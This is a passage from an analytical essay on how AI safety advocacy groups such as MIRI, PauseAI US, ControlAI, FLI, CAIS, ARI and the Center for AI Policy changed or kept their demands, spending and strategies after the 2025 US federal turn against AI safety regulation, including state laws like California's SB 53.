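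A group may have good reasons not to publish its exit condition. An official who reads the second model statement learns that ignoring the group for a year will get rid of most of its lobbyists. Donors may also hesitate to fund a programme with a published condition for ending it. The group could instead give a dated copy to its board or main funder and publish it after the decision. A condition that leaders can quietly rewrite after a bad year is not much better than none, so if the group changes the condition in the meantime, it should keep the old version and write down why.

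## Groups that kept the same demand through 2025

Both before and after the 2025 reversal, MIRI, PauseAI US, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted governments to stop the most advanced AI development. ControlAI is a nonprofit with British and American arms that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. FLI, a larger nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants, organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. MIRI and FLI spent more in 2025 than in 2024, ControlAI expanded beyond Britain, and PauseAI US kept campaigning.

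Groups that did policy work because time was short would be expected to keep the same demand through 2025. But so would groups that mainly addressed the public, because the public had not lost interest when the White House did.

### What they asked for

MIRI kept its demand for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. In September 2025 it published a draft treaty for this purpose, and later developed it into a draft international agreement. MIRI wrote out its very large request in legal detail, whereas a group driven by political opportunity would be expected to ask for less.

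PauseAI US (2024) asked for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development, and the group still uses the same sentence to describe itself to donors. It has never thought it needed to win the treaty to be useful. It expects most of its effect to come from moving the Overton window (the range of policies people regard as acceptable), so that more moderate safety measures become possible. It therefore has little reason to lower its demand when the chance of winning a treaty falls.

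*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors, was the group's plan before the reversal. It sought a response to extinction risk that would hold for at least 20 years. In Britain, ControlAI made the milder request that lawmakers publicly acknowledge the risk and support targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. In the United States, where it began work in mid-2025, it asks for a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It also refuses to support policies that it thinks do nothing about extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres. This refusal is some evidence that ControlAI doesn't simply back whatever is politically available.

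FLI's demand grew. Its 2023 letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Close the Gates* (2023, revised September 2024), Anthony Aguirre, who now runs FLI, argued that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI at all. In October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. *Cheat Sheet*, a guide for volunteers who meet legislators, reports that the statement has more than 136,000 signatures.

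Some of the groups adapted their language without scaling back their demands. Felix De Simone, the PauseAI US lobbyist, was already describing a pause to congressional staff as "pro-safe innovation" in 2024, and ControlAI's British supporters now call superintelligence a national security threat.

Keeping the same demand counts against the idea that these groups simply follow officials' interest, but it fits short timelines less well than it may seem to. A worldwide treaty is among the slowest policies to put in place, so a group that expected to have three years might prefer something that could take effect sooner. Asking for the treaty anyway makes sense if, as MIRI believes, nothing less would prevent disaster.

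### Money and staff

In December 2024, after Trump's election but before the reversal, MIRI expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. MIRI (2025) put the actual figure at about $7.1 million, so the reversal had no visible effect on its budget. Its median projection for 2026 was $8 million. From 2019 to 2024, its annual spending ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, peaking in 2020, when its team was largest and still worked mainly on technical research.

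Spending by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed far more. FLI's 2024 figures below come from its *Audited Financial Statements*, and its 2025 figures come from its *Financial Statements*. PauseAI US's 2024 figure comes from a summary of its tax filing in Lucidodata's *PAUSEAI US*, and its 2025 figure is the sum of the costs that the group planned for in November 2024.

| Group | Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
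|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Spending | $5.6 million (projected) | $7.1 million |
| MIRI | Reserves at year end | $16 million (projected) | $10 million, before new donations |
| PauseAI US | Spending | $249,000 | about $300,000 (planned) |
| PauseAI US | Full-time staff | 3 | – |
| ControlAI | Staff | – | fewer than 15 |
| ControlAI | Lawmakers briefed | just starting | more than 200 by January 2026 |
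| FLI | Total spending | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |
| FLI | Grants to other charities | $7.3 million | $26.7 million |
| FLI | Its own programmes | $8.6 million | $17.6 million |
| FLI | Marketing and communications | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| FLI | Payroll | $3.6 million | $5.0 million |

MIRI's use of its reserves is the most useful evidence here, because it could have saved the money or spent it on research. It continued only a small amount of technical alignment research and let its reserves fall by about $6 million. Its projected 2026 spending of $8 million included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance, and the rest for operations.

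MIRI then ran its first fundraiser in six years to rebuild its savings, which were $6 million short of the two years of reserves it likes to hold. According to MIRI, it raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, before further gifts in 2026. Two years of reserves is a normal precaution for a group whose researchers' median estimate was nine years to AGI, though a group convinced it had only two years left would probably spend faster.

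FLI also had unusual freedom to choose. No donor had restricted how it could spend its money, and 99 percent of its 2025 revenue came from one source, the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI explains in its *Finances* that part of a large 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin serves as an endowment, and that it did only limited fundraising in 2025. It seems to have drawn on money that it or its affiliates already controlled. It could have saved this money for a friendlier government, but it doubled spending on its own programmes and tripled spending on marketing.

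But a steady belief that time is short does not explain such a jump either. FLI's own programmes had grown from $6.1 million in 2023 to $8.6 million in 2024, so part of the rise may come from an expansion that began while governments were still receptive. The accounts also don't separate AI policy from FLI's other work. The growth could reflect a better chance of reaching the public, the need to defend state AI laws, or a larger transfer from the foundation.

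PauseAI US stayed open partly because of a donor with a fairly short timeline. In November 2024 it had only enough money to last until the end of the year, after receiving nothing in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a major funder of AI safety work. It then raised $100,000, which it described as more than a third of what it needed for 2025. The donor gave $90,000 of this in bitcoin and wrote that a global moratorium was pretty much the only way people would survive the next five to ten years.

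ControlAI started briefing British lawmakers only in late 2024, so its record shows little about how groups react to a reversal. ControlAI (2026) described its budget only as small compared with the problem. Germany's Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists donations of €110,001 to €120,000 in February–December 2025 for a ControlAI entity with a Washington address. That amount may not include the money for ControlAI's British work.

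The four groups are also less independent of one another than they look. Jaan Tallinn finances the SFF, which matched donations to MIRI, and sits on FLI's board. FLI has since given $200,000 to PauseAI US, according to the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). If people who share a view of AI risk fund several groups, that shared view may partly explain why all of those groups kept the same demand.

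### The book as a policy campaign

MIRI's largest project of 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, and that its main purpose was to raise an alarm and spur the world to act.

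MIRI designed its communications to influence policy both directly and through voters. In its May 2024 strategy, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It also hoped to reach some of their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. The book's endorsements suited this plan. They came from a retired three-star general and several former directors of the White House National Security Council, as well as from Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg. When the book came out, MIRI put the draft treaty on the book's website so that readers who accepted the argument could see what governments might do.

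The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its authors' interviews drew millions of views. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, but MIRI did not claim that it had produced any government action. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a donor who compared AI safety groups judged that the launch had gone better than about three-quarters of the outcomes they would have predicted a year earlier, but thought it was too early to know the book's lasting effect.

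The book is weaker evidence of MIRI's reasons than its prominence suggests, because publishing it in 2025 mostly carried out an existing plan. MIRI's May 2024 strategy already listed "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online companion among the projects it was exploring, so MIRI chose this approach at least eight months before the reversal. Its plans for 2026 are more informative because it made them after a year of federal hostility. MIRI intended to produce less new material, help others who were raising the alarm, respond faster to news and enlarge its communications team of about seven. It had not decided whether to hire one or two people or many more, partly because it did not know how much money it would raise.

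### Whether their audiences had stopped listening

The White House had lost interest in AI safety, but these groups spent much of their time on individual legislators, many of whom had never thought about the subject.

De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices by November 2024. He found that many had not heard of loss of control, and that they were more receptive than one might expect. PauseAI US has since counted 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. In 2024 its two main activities were protesting and lobbying. It now lists media work (including protests), volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying, and it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states.

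Some of this work was defensive. In May 2025 PauseAI US organised letters to Congress against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and it later credited 500 calls with helping to stop such a measure. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* noted that the group's protests had produced no big visible effects over the previous year, and treated this as weak evidence against protesting. The donor still planned to give PauseAI US $40,000, partly because nobody else seemed to be running similar messaging campaigns. A group guided by political opportunity might have stopped protesting after seeing so little response.

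ControlAI's experience in Britain is a clearer case of an opportunity that remained. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, a period that included the Paris summit and the renaming of the British institute. About one in three of the lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's statement, although people had told the group that no lawmaker would back such strong wording. Around 80 to 85 percent were only modestly familiar with AI, and several, especially MPs, said technology companies often lobbied them about its benefits. García Martínez advised other advocates not to "obsess over context", citing Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration as an example of an issue that would soon pass.

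By January 2026, according to ControlAI, more than 110 British lawmakers supported its campaign, about half of those it had briefed. Its work also led to two debates in the House of Lords. These results probably overstate how receptive Parliament was, because lawmakers who accept a briefing are likely to be more interested than the rest, and signing a statement commits them to little. But the share who signed rose during a year when the government was supposedly losing interest. The government also retained some interest. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

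Some members of the US Congress were also receptive. In June 2025, members of a House committee on China discussed superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described their awareness as unthinkable only months earlier. ControlAI began briefing Congress around then and has since met more than 100 members and staff.

So these groups had not clearly lost their political opportunity. If that opportunity lay with the public or with newly interested legislators, their decision to stay is almost no evidence of whether their reason was short timelines or political opportunity.

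### Public opinion as another opening

There is a good case that these groups stayed because public concern gave them a different political opportunity. A survey by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov found that 79 percent of people in Britain supported creating an AI regulator, and 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. PauseAI US claims to speak for "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI." MIRI reported that strangers and friends had become more aware of the danger and took it more seriously. On this view, FLI's larger marketing budget and ControlAI's more than 160,000 messages from constituents to British and American lawmakers were ways to use that concern while governments were less helpful.

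MIRI wrote in late 2025 that the next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity." This could mean that people were unusually ready to listen, or that only a few years remained to stop superintelligence. MIRI did not say which it meant, and it was asking for donations at the time, so the phrase is poor evidence for either reading. It shows only that a group with an urgent message could still describe 2025 as a time of opportunity.

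Polls alone do not show that a policy window was open. People can favour a regulator without caring enough to change their vote, and one British parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Constituents' letters and calls are better evidence because they take some effort. But ControlAI and PauseAI US built tools that make contacting a lawmaker easier, so the number of letters and calls partly reflects how well these groups organised people who already agreed with them.

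The public-opinion explanation fits ControlAI best. ControlAI calls Britain its proof of concept and cited its results there to justify expanding to other countries. Its move into the United States fits the explanation less well, because the White House was then strongly opposed to AI safety regulation. But the leading AI companies are mostly American, so a campaign for a global ban could hardly avoid the country for long.

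MIRI's conduct fits both short timelines and political opportunity. It spent its reserves and kept an extreme demand, as a group worried about time would, but the public response that had helped draw it into policy in 2023 also had not faded by 2025. FLI is harder to judge. Its spending suggests that it probably did not simply depend on officials' goodwill, but a long-planned expansion could have produced similar financial accounts.

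PauseAI US seems to have needed neither reason. In November 2024, Elmore said what the group would do under any president, and it did roughly that. Because she made that commitment before the reversal, the group's follow-through is fairly good evidence of its motives.

A group that stays because the public is listening should cut back if the public stops listening. Evidence suggests that public interest grew in 2025, so what these groups did that year doesn't show whether any of them would cut back if interest fell. MIRI planned to hire someone in 2026 to measure which arguments and forms of communication were working, which might help it notice if people were losing interest.

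## Groups that changed their message or moved to the states

The most common response to the reversal fell between holding firm and leaving. Many groups kept working on policy but presented their proposals as ways to protect national security or stay ahead of China. Leicht noted in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that by May 2025, most AI policy proposals contained at least a few lines about beating China or securing American leadership. Other groups worked in state legislatures and spent much of 2025 trying to stop Congress from overriding the states.

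Comparing what these groups asked for before and after shows whether they changed their aims or only their vocabulary.

### From safety to security

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made the most visible change. It published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, and in 2024 its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047 in California. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation.

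Six months later Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, published *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with a former head of Google and the head, at the time, of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats superintelligence as a matter of national security and proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. If one country seems about to control a superintelligence, or to lose control of one, its rivals can sabotage the project first by hacking or physically damaging it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected fear of sabotage to deter every country, much as the prospect of mutual destruction restrains nuclear powers. They also wanted governments to track advanced chips the way they track fissile material.

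The strategy kept the older worry about loss of control, listing it as one of three threats along with rivalry between states and terrorism. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that if people let AI improve itself repeatedly, they should do it in a controlled environment after long preparation, not under extreme competitive pressure. They also opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that rivals would sabotage it. Their opposition suggests that they were not just trying to please China hawks.

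The policy demands changed much more. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. According to *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, CAIS's Action Fund asked for export controls, mandatory location tracking for advanced chips, better intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities, and secure supply chains for drones. The only demand it kept on American developers was for stronger reporting requirements. The fund's summary leaves out the mandatory safety protocols and liability in SB 1047. The fund also suggested that the AI Safety Institute could turn to enforcing export controls, a very different job from testing models.

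Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, changed less than its language suggests. It sent the White House 26 recommendations under the headings of national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). The first was to empower the AI Safety Institute "to protect national security", and the twentieth was to strengthen the same institute on the grounds that China was investing in reliable AI and the United States had to stay ahead.

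ARI had wanted this before the election. In October 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) led a joint letter asking Congress to write the institute into law and warning that other countries might otherwise set the rules. ARI's argument from competition also predated the election. When the group launched in March 2024, it spoke of protecting the public while keeping America's competitive advantage, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024).

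ARI also kept asking for whistleblower protections. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a 2024 letter asking members of Congress to pass them nationally. In 2025 ARI asked again for protections, which it wanted to cover dangerous activity that was not clearly illegal. It proposed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reporting scheme as a model, which fits its launch promise to borrow rules from industries such as nuclear energy.

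ARI softened its position on compulsion. It asked for voluntary incident reporting, and wanted safeguards against weapons of mass destruction to be a condition of government contracts, so the requirement would not have applied to developers without such contracts. It also asked for several things with little connection to catastrophic risk, such as faster building permits for data centres and research into substitutes for rare-earth metals.

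The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is harder to compare. One of its researchers co-wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which urged developers to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* organised its advice around building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt. The emphasis is different, but the 2024 paper was written by ten people from many institutions and doesn't represent IAPS's whole agenda that year.

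| Group | Before 2025 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Reduce the risk of extinction | Loss of control is one of three main threats | Same concern in a security argument |
| CAIS | Safety protocols and liability for developers | Stronger reporting by developers | Smaller demand |
| CAIS | AI safety legislation in California | Chip tracking, deterrence, domestic industry | New agenda |
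| ARI | Write the AI Safety Institute into law | Fund and strengthen the institute | Much the same |
| ARI | Protect whistleblowers | Protect whistleblowers | Same |
| ARI | Adapt rules from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy | Conditions in contracts, voluntary incident reports | Less binding |
| IAPS | Reporting of safety-critical information (one joint paper) | Trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries | Different emphasis |

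CAIS therefore built a new agenda around an old fear, while ARI mostly kept its agenda and asked for less compulsion.

Some of these requests matched what the White House did next. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 included government expertise on AI-assisted weapons, research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and a standard-setting role for CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed all three. Researchers at IAPS praised the plan's provisions for monitoring foreign AI projects and saw a use for location tracking in enforcing export controls. This doesn't prove that the groups persuaded anyone, because an administration preoccupied with China might have wanted these things anyway. The administration also ignored requests that conflicted with its aims. In March, ARI asked it to keep and strengthen a Biden-era framework that limited chip exports by country,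 but the administration had scrapped the framework by late May.

### Leicht's objection to a new label

Leicht had warned against relabelling in February 2025, before CAIS and ARI published their proposals. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argued that the methods of 2023 had worked because politicians knew little about AI and were glad to hear from experts. Two years later, many politicians thought they understood AI, and they could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

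Leicht imagined a former "head of AI safety" returning to Congress as "head of AI security" with the same warnings about open models and loss of control. Someone would ask what the difference was, and the advocate could not answer that "security sounds great to Republicans". Nor had it worked for advocates to add export controls and secure data centres to their old list of recommendations. Leicht thought they had to decide which of their 2023 recommendations to give up, and he saw very little discussion of that.

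This reflected a worry about political leverage. People tell pollsters that they favour AI safety rules but do not rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated the issue with Democrats, who had not adopted it, so the association hurt safety advocates and Democratic victories did not help them. Advocates could also try to get both parties to quietly pass rules that few voters would notice, but that approach works best for cheap policies, and safety rules looked expensive.

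In his May essay, he explained why so many groups had changed their message anyway. Trump's re-election coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which convinced many people in the field that transformative AI might be developed during his term. They concluded that it was "now or never", and that a group that could not appeal to this administration might never get another chance to be heard.

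Leicht thought the change would hurt these groups with both parties. Republican staff could recognise a sudden conversion, and a group that made one would lose its reputation for neutral expertise. Democrats were looking for a technology platform of their own and might reject ideas that sounded Republican. He also thought the talk of an AI race had helped the administration defend a decision on chip exports that most of these groups opposed.

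His one exception was that someone who expects AI to improve itself so quickly that policy stops mattering after a few years could reasonably dismiss most of his argument. For example, suppose that sounding Republican gains a group 2 units of influence before 2029 but loses it 5 units afterwards. The change is worthwhile only if the group thinks there is less than a 40 percent chance that its later influence will matter. Changing its message is therefore stronger evidence that a group believes in short timelines when it expects to lose more influence later.

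Those who had adopted the security argument did not answer Leicht directly, but they defended the argument's substance. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, director Varun Krovi called the strategy the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) treated security as an accurate description of the problem. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they replied to critics of the deterrence plan that capable states would not passively allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance.

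A reader of Leicht's February essay made a similar point, writing that safety is about the harm we might do to others and security is about the harm others might do to us. An AI system that could escape its makers' control is a threat to the state, so even officials who don't care about the moral argument have a reason to listen. The forum post *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* also welcomed reframing, because the movement seemed to outsiders to talk only about stopping AI from killing everyone. A commenter replied that this was still what they cared about.

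CAIS can better defend itself against Leicht's criticism because it did change its agenda. But it now asks for offensive cyber weapons to use against rival AI projects, so it has to answer Leicht's question of whether advocates who used to worry about an arms race can sincerely join a security platform. ARI is more exposed to the charge of relabelling, though less than it first appears, because it had talked about American competitiveness from the start.

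### The fight over state laws

Groups that worked in the states soon had to defend that work in Washington. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the draft budget bill. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) pointed out that both Democratic and Republican states were writing AI laws.

Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass without the usual 60 votes, but only if its provisions are mainly about money. In early June the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to comply to receive certain federal broadband funds. According to Transformer, Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey on the left opposed the plan, as did Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right. Greene said she was not voting for "the development of Skynet". A group of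 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, also asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

Encode, a youth-led group formerly called Encode Justice, ran a coalition of more than 200 organisations against the moratorium (AI News, *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to clash*, 2025). On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Marshall, Elliott and Wood, *New Laws Show How States Are Checking AI Developers*, 2025).

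It is hard to say how much of this the safety groups achieved. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credited real popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as Blackburn and Steve Bannon. He thought PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. He also thought the opposition persuaded senators because it did not look organised, so a larger campaign by safety groups beforehand might have weakened it. Yet he admired Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with narrow causes such as laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

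The day after the vote, the law firm Debevoise wrote that federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, now appeared unlikely. Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA* (2025) was right about that summer but not about the rest of the year:

- In September Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from some federal rules for up to ten years.
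- In the autumn an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed.
- On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Leicht reported that experts disputed its legality and that even its supporters saw it as a stopgap.
- In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, they focused on overriding state rules while supporting targeted measures on child safety.

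In 2025, Adam Billen of Encode predicted something like the last step, saying that someone would propose a federal AI standard as a compromise and that its real effect would be to override state laws. In an interview with The New Republic, Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and its successor, compared the pre-emption campaign to *Night of the Living Dead* because it kept coming back.

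### California, New York and Illinois

Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the sponsors of SB 1047, returned in 2025 with a smaller bill, SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a newer group, joined them as a sponsor. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It applies in full to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025) traces that threshold to the negotiations over the bill. Lawfare adds that developers must set up anonymous internal channels for warnings and may not use contracts to silence staff. The law took effect in January 2026.

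In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

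In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is otherwise similar to the California and New York laws. The audits will begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thought California's SB 53 left out the most important thing, a requirement that a developer's safety practices be adequate. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI pointed out that a company could comply while announcing that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it thought the risk unimportant, and that it could drop a promise by publishing a new policy. In 2026 ARI made the same complaint about all three states, none of which has such a requirement.

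Leicht objected to state campaigns for a different reason. In February 2025 he called them poisoned "quick wins". He doubted that a Texas law would affect how superintelligence turned out, and thought opponents would blame the safety movement for every clumsy clause in state bills. In his view, advocates would get something to show their funders but lose credibility they would need in Congress.

An essay in Lawfare about the RAISE Act made the opposite case, replying to three writers who wanted targeted federal rules but kept opposing actual bills. It argued that rejecting a state law in favour of a federal one makes sense only if you can describe a better law and have reason to expect Congress to pass it. It added that Congress would probably produce something worse, since most proposed AI legislation is badly written.

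Events since then support both sides a little. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported hearing that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason for a federal block, and the executive order came once it was clear that New York would legislate too. This is roughly the backlash Leicht feared. But Republicans in Congress had tried to block state laws months before SB 53 passed, so the law cannot have started the push for a federal block. Leicht also had not expected the state laws to be useful as a model for federal law, but by January 2026 he was listing a federal version of SB 53 among the likely parts of a deal in the next Congress.

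### Whether the core demand survived

The groups behind SB 53, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had campaigned for SB 1047 in Sacramento while Biden was president, so they hardly moved to the states. They also had a good reason, unrelated to Washington, to ask for less in 2025, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the more demanding bill, before Trump won the election. Their conduct is therefore poor evidence of how they reacted to the reversal. Like most work in the states that year, it also fits both short timelines and political opportunity.

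The dates laws take effect could help distinguish short timelines from political opportunity as a group's motive. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. The audits in Illinois will begin about a year and a half after the law was signed, which is late for anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A group driven mainly by short timelines should have been willing to accept a much weaker audit requirement to get it sooner. The negotiating records would show whether anyone offered to do so.

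CAIS moved from state to federal policy. It had co-sponsored SB 1047 but was not among the sponsors of SB 53, and its main proposals of 2025 were for the federal government. Political opportunity could explain the move, since security officials were one of the few federal audiences still interested in the dangers of AI. Short timelines could also explain it, since California cannot track chips abroad or deter China.

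It matters more that CAIS kept loss of control in its argument. The Commerce Department left that risk out when it announced CAISI's new role in June, which suggests that including it gained CAIS little support there. On the other hand, CAIS stopped giving priority to safety protocols and liability. If its leaders still thought those were necessary to prevent a catastrophe, the change looks politically motivated. But they may have changed their minds. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that voluntary pauses could not stop competing states, and someone who believes that has a reason to put deterrence ahead of domestic rules under any president.

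ARI's record is the most complete of the three. In March 2025 it told the White House that agencies could begin carrying out its recommendations that year, and that American companies might build human-level AI within four years. This sounds urgent, but the White House had asked for actions it could take, and most groups would have offered quick ones. By November ARI was arguing for binding standards on safety practices, while the administration was still hostile to them. A group driven by political opportunity should ask for more after officials become receptive, and the White House had not. But Congress was a more promising audience by then, after the 99–1 vote, so ARI may have asked for voluntary measures in March and binding ones in November partly because it was addressing different people.

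*Our Priorities*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also sets a condition for giving up the states, opposing pre-emption until strong federal guardrails exist. ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would bind a handful of frontier developers, expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and leave states free to set stricter rules. The White House had made overriding state laws the centre of its own framework five months earlier, so ARI does not appear to be simply taking whatever officials offer.

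## Funders, and the closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, closed in 2025 for lack of money, though it wanted to continue its policy work. That April, it had rewritten its main proposal to suit Republicans, and it planned to keep lobbying Congress. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of its own reason for doing policy work, but perhaps better evidence of its donors' reasons.

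### A group that expected to wait

CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It made its first professional hires the following winter, and much of the original team left soon after. The staff reached ten only in January 2025. By May 2025, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It tried to meet most of the staff responsible for AI in both chambers about once a quarter. Green-Lowe was startled by how many of them had never heard that AI could be catastrophic.

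CAIP's model law would have made developers of the most advanced AI systems hire private auditors. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block a release if it found them unsatisfactory. The bill would also have made developers share liability for catastrophes, required reports on large sales of AI chips, and let the government act immediately against an AI system that was escaping human control. CAIP published the first version in April 2024. The April 2025 version relied more on private auditors and less on federal bureaucracy, a change CAIP thought Republicans would prefer, but it still required the audits and let the government block a release.

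CAIP did not ask for a pause. When it raised the idea of banning research on superintelligence, congressional staff stared blankly and the meeting soon ended, but when it raised mandatory audits, staff invited it back. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better but saw nothing CAIP could do to bring one about. He still wanted the government to be able to impose a pause later. The government had no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to interpret one, and the bill would have started to fix both problems.

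Green-Lowe gave two reasons for working on Congress. It is powerful enough to override the wishes of very rich companies, and it rarely repeals its own laws, so a victory now would still count "during the critical time period". A new president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, and the federal government can overrule a state. Green-Lowe gave no date for the critical period, but a law's durability matters most if the important decisions will come after the current president leaves office. It would matter less to someone who expected transformative AI within two years.

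CAIP also expected to wait. Green-Lowe wrote that Congress might do nothing for years, however skilled the advocates were. He wanted its members to be comfortable with CAIP's proposals by the time a mass movement or a disaster made them want to act, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had when they led to the PATRIOT Act. In his view, advocates had wasted the political opportunity of spring 2023 because they had neither a concrete policy nor a political network.

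A group following this strategy is opportunity-driven, but it is already preparing for the next opportunity, so it has no reason to leave when the current one ends. The prediction that opportunity-driven groups will cut back in bad years therefore applies only to groups that depended on officials being receptive at the time.

CAIP's results were modest. Three fairly senior members of Congress accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. In the spring of 2025, several offices invited it to propose additions to the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. By its own account, then, some congressional offices were still willing to hear from it after the White House had lost interest.

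### How the money ran out

Raising money had been easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting a new employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe then appealed to the public for donations and warned that without them he would have to lay off the whole team at the end of the month.

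He had considered and rejected a smaller CAIP. Two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Offices also asked whom the group represented and what other organisations thought of its bill, so the lobbyists needed organisers and policy experts to support them. This makes it hard to follow the advice that a group should keep a small core of staff in hostile years. But CAIP had done most of its work with the equivalent of about six full-time people, and a group that might wait years for an opening needs some way to keep its costs low until then.

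Eight possible funders turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the writer Scott Alexander, and JueYan Zhang, who runs another AI safety fund. Green-Lowe said none of them offered a specific criticism. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, or that they had heard from others that CAIP was not a good use of money. The appeal failed, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, that the group was closing for lack of funds.

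### Why donors stopped paying

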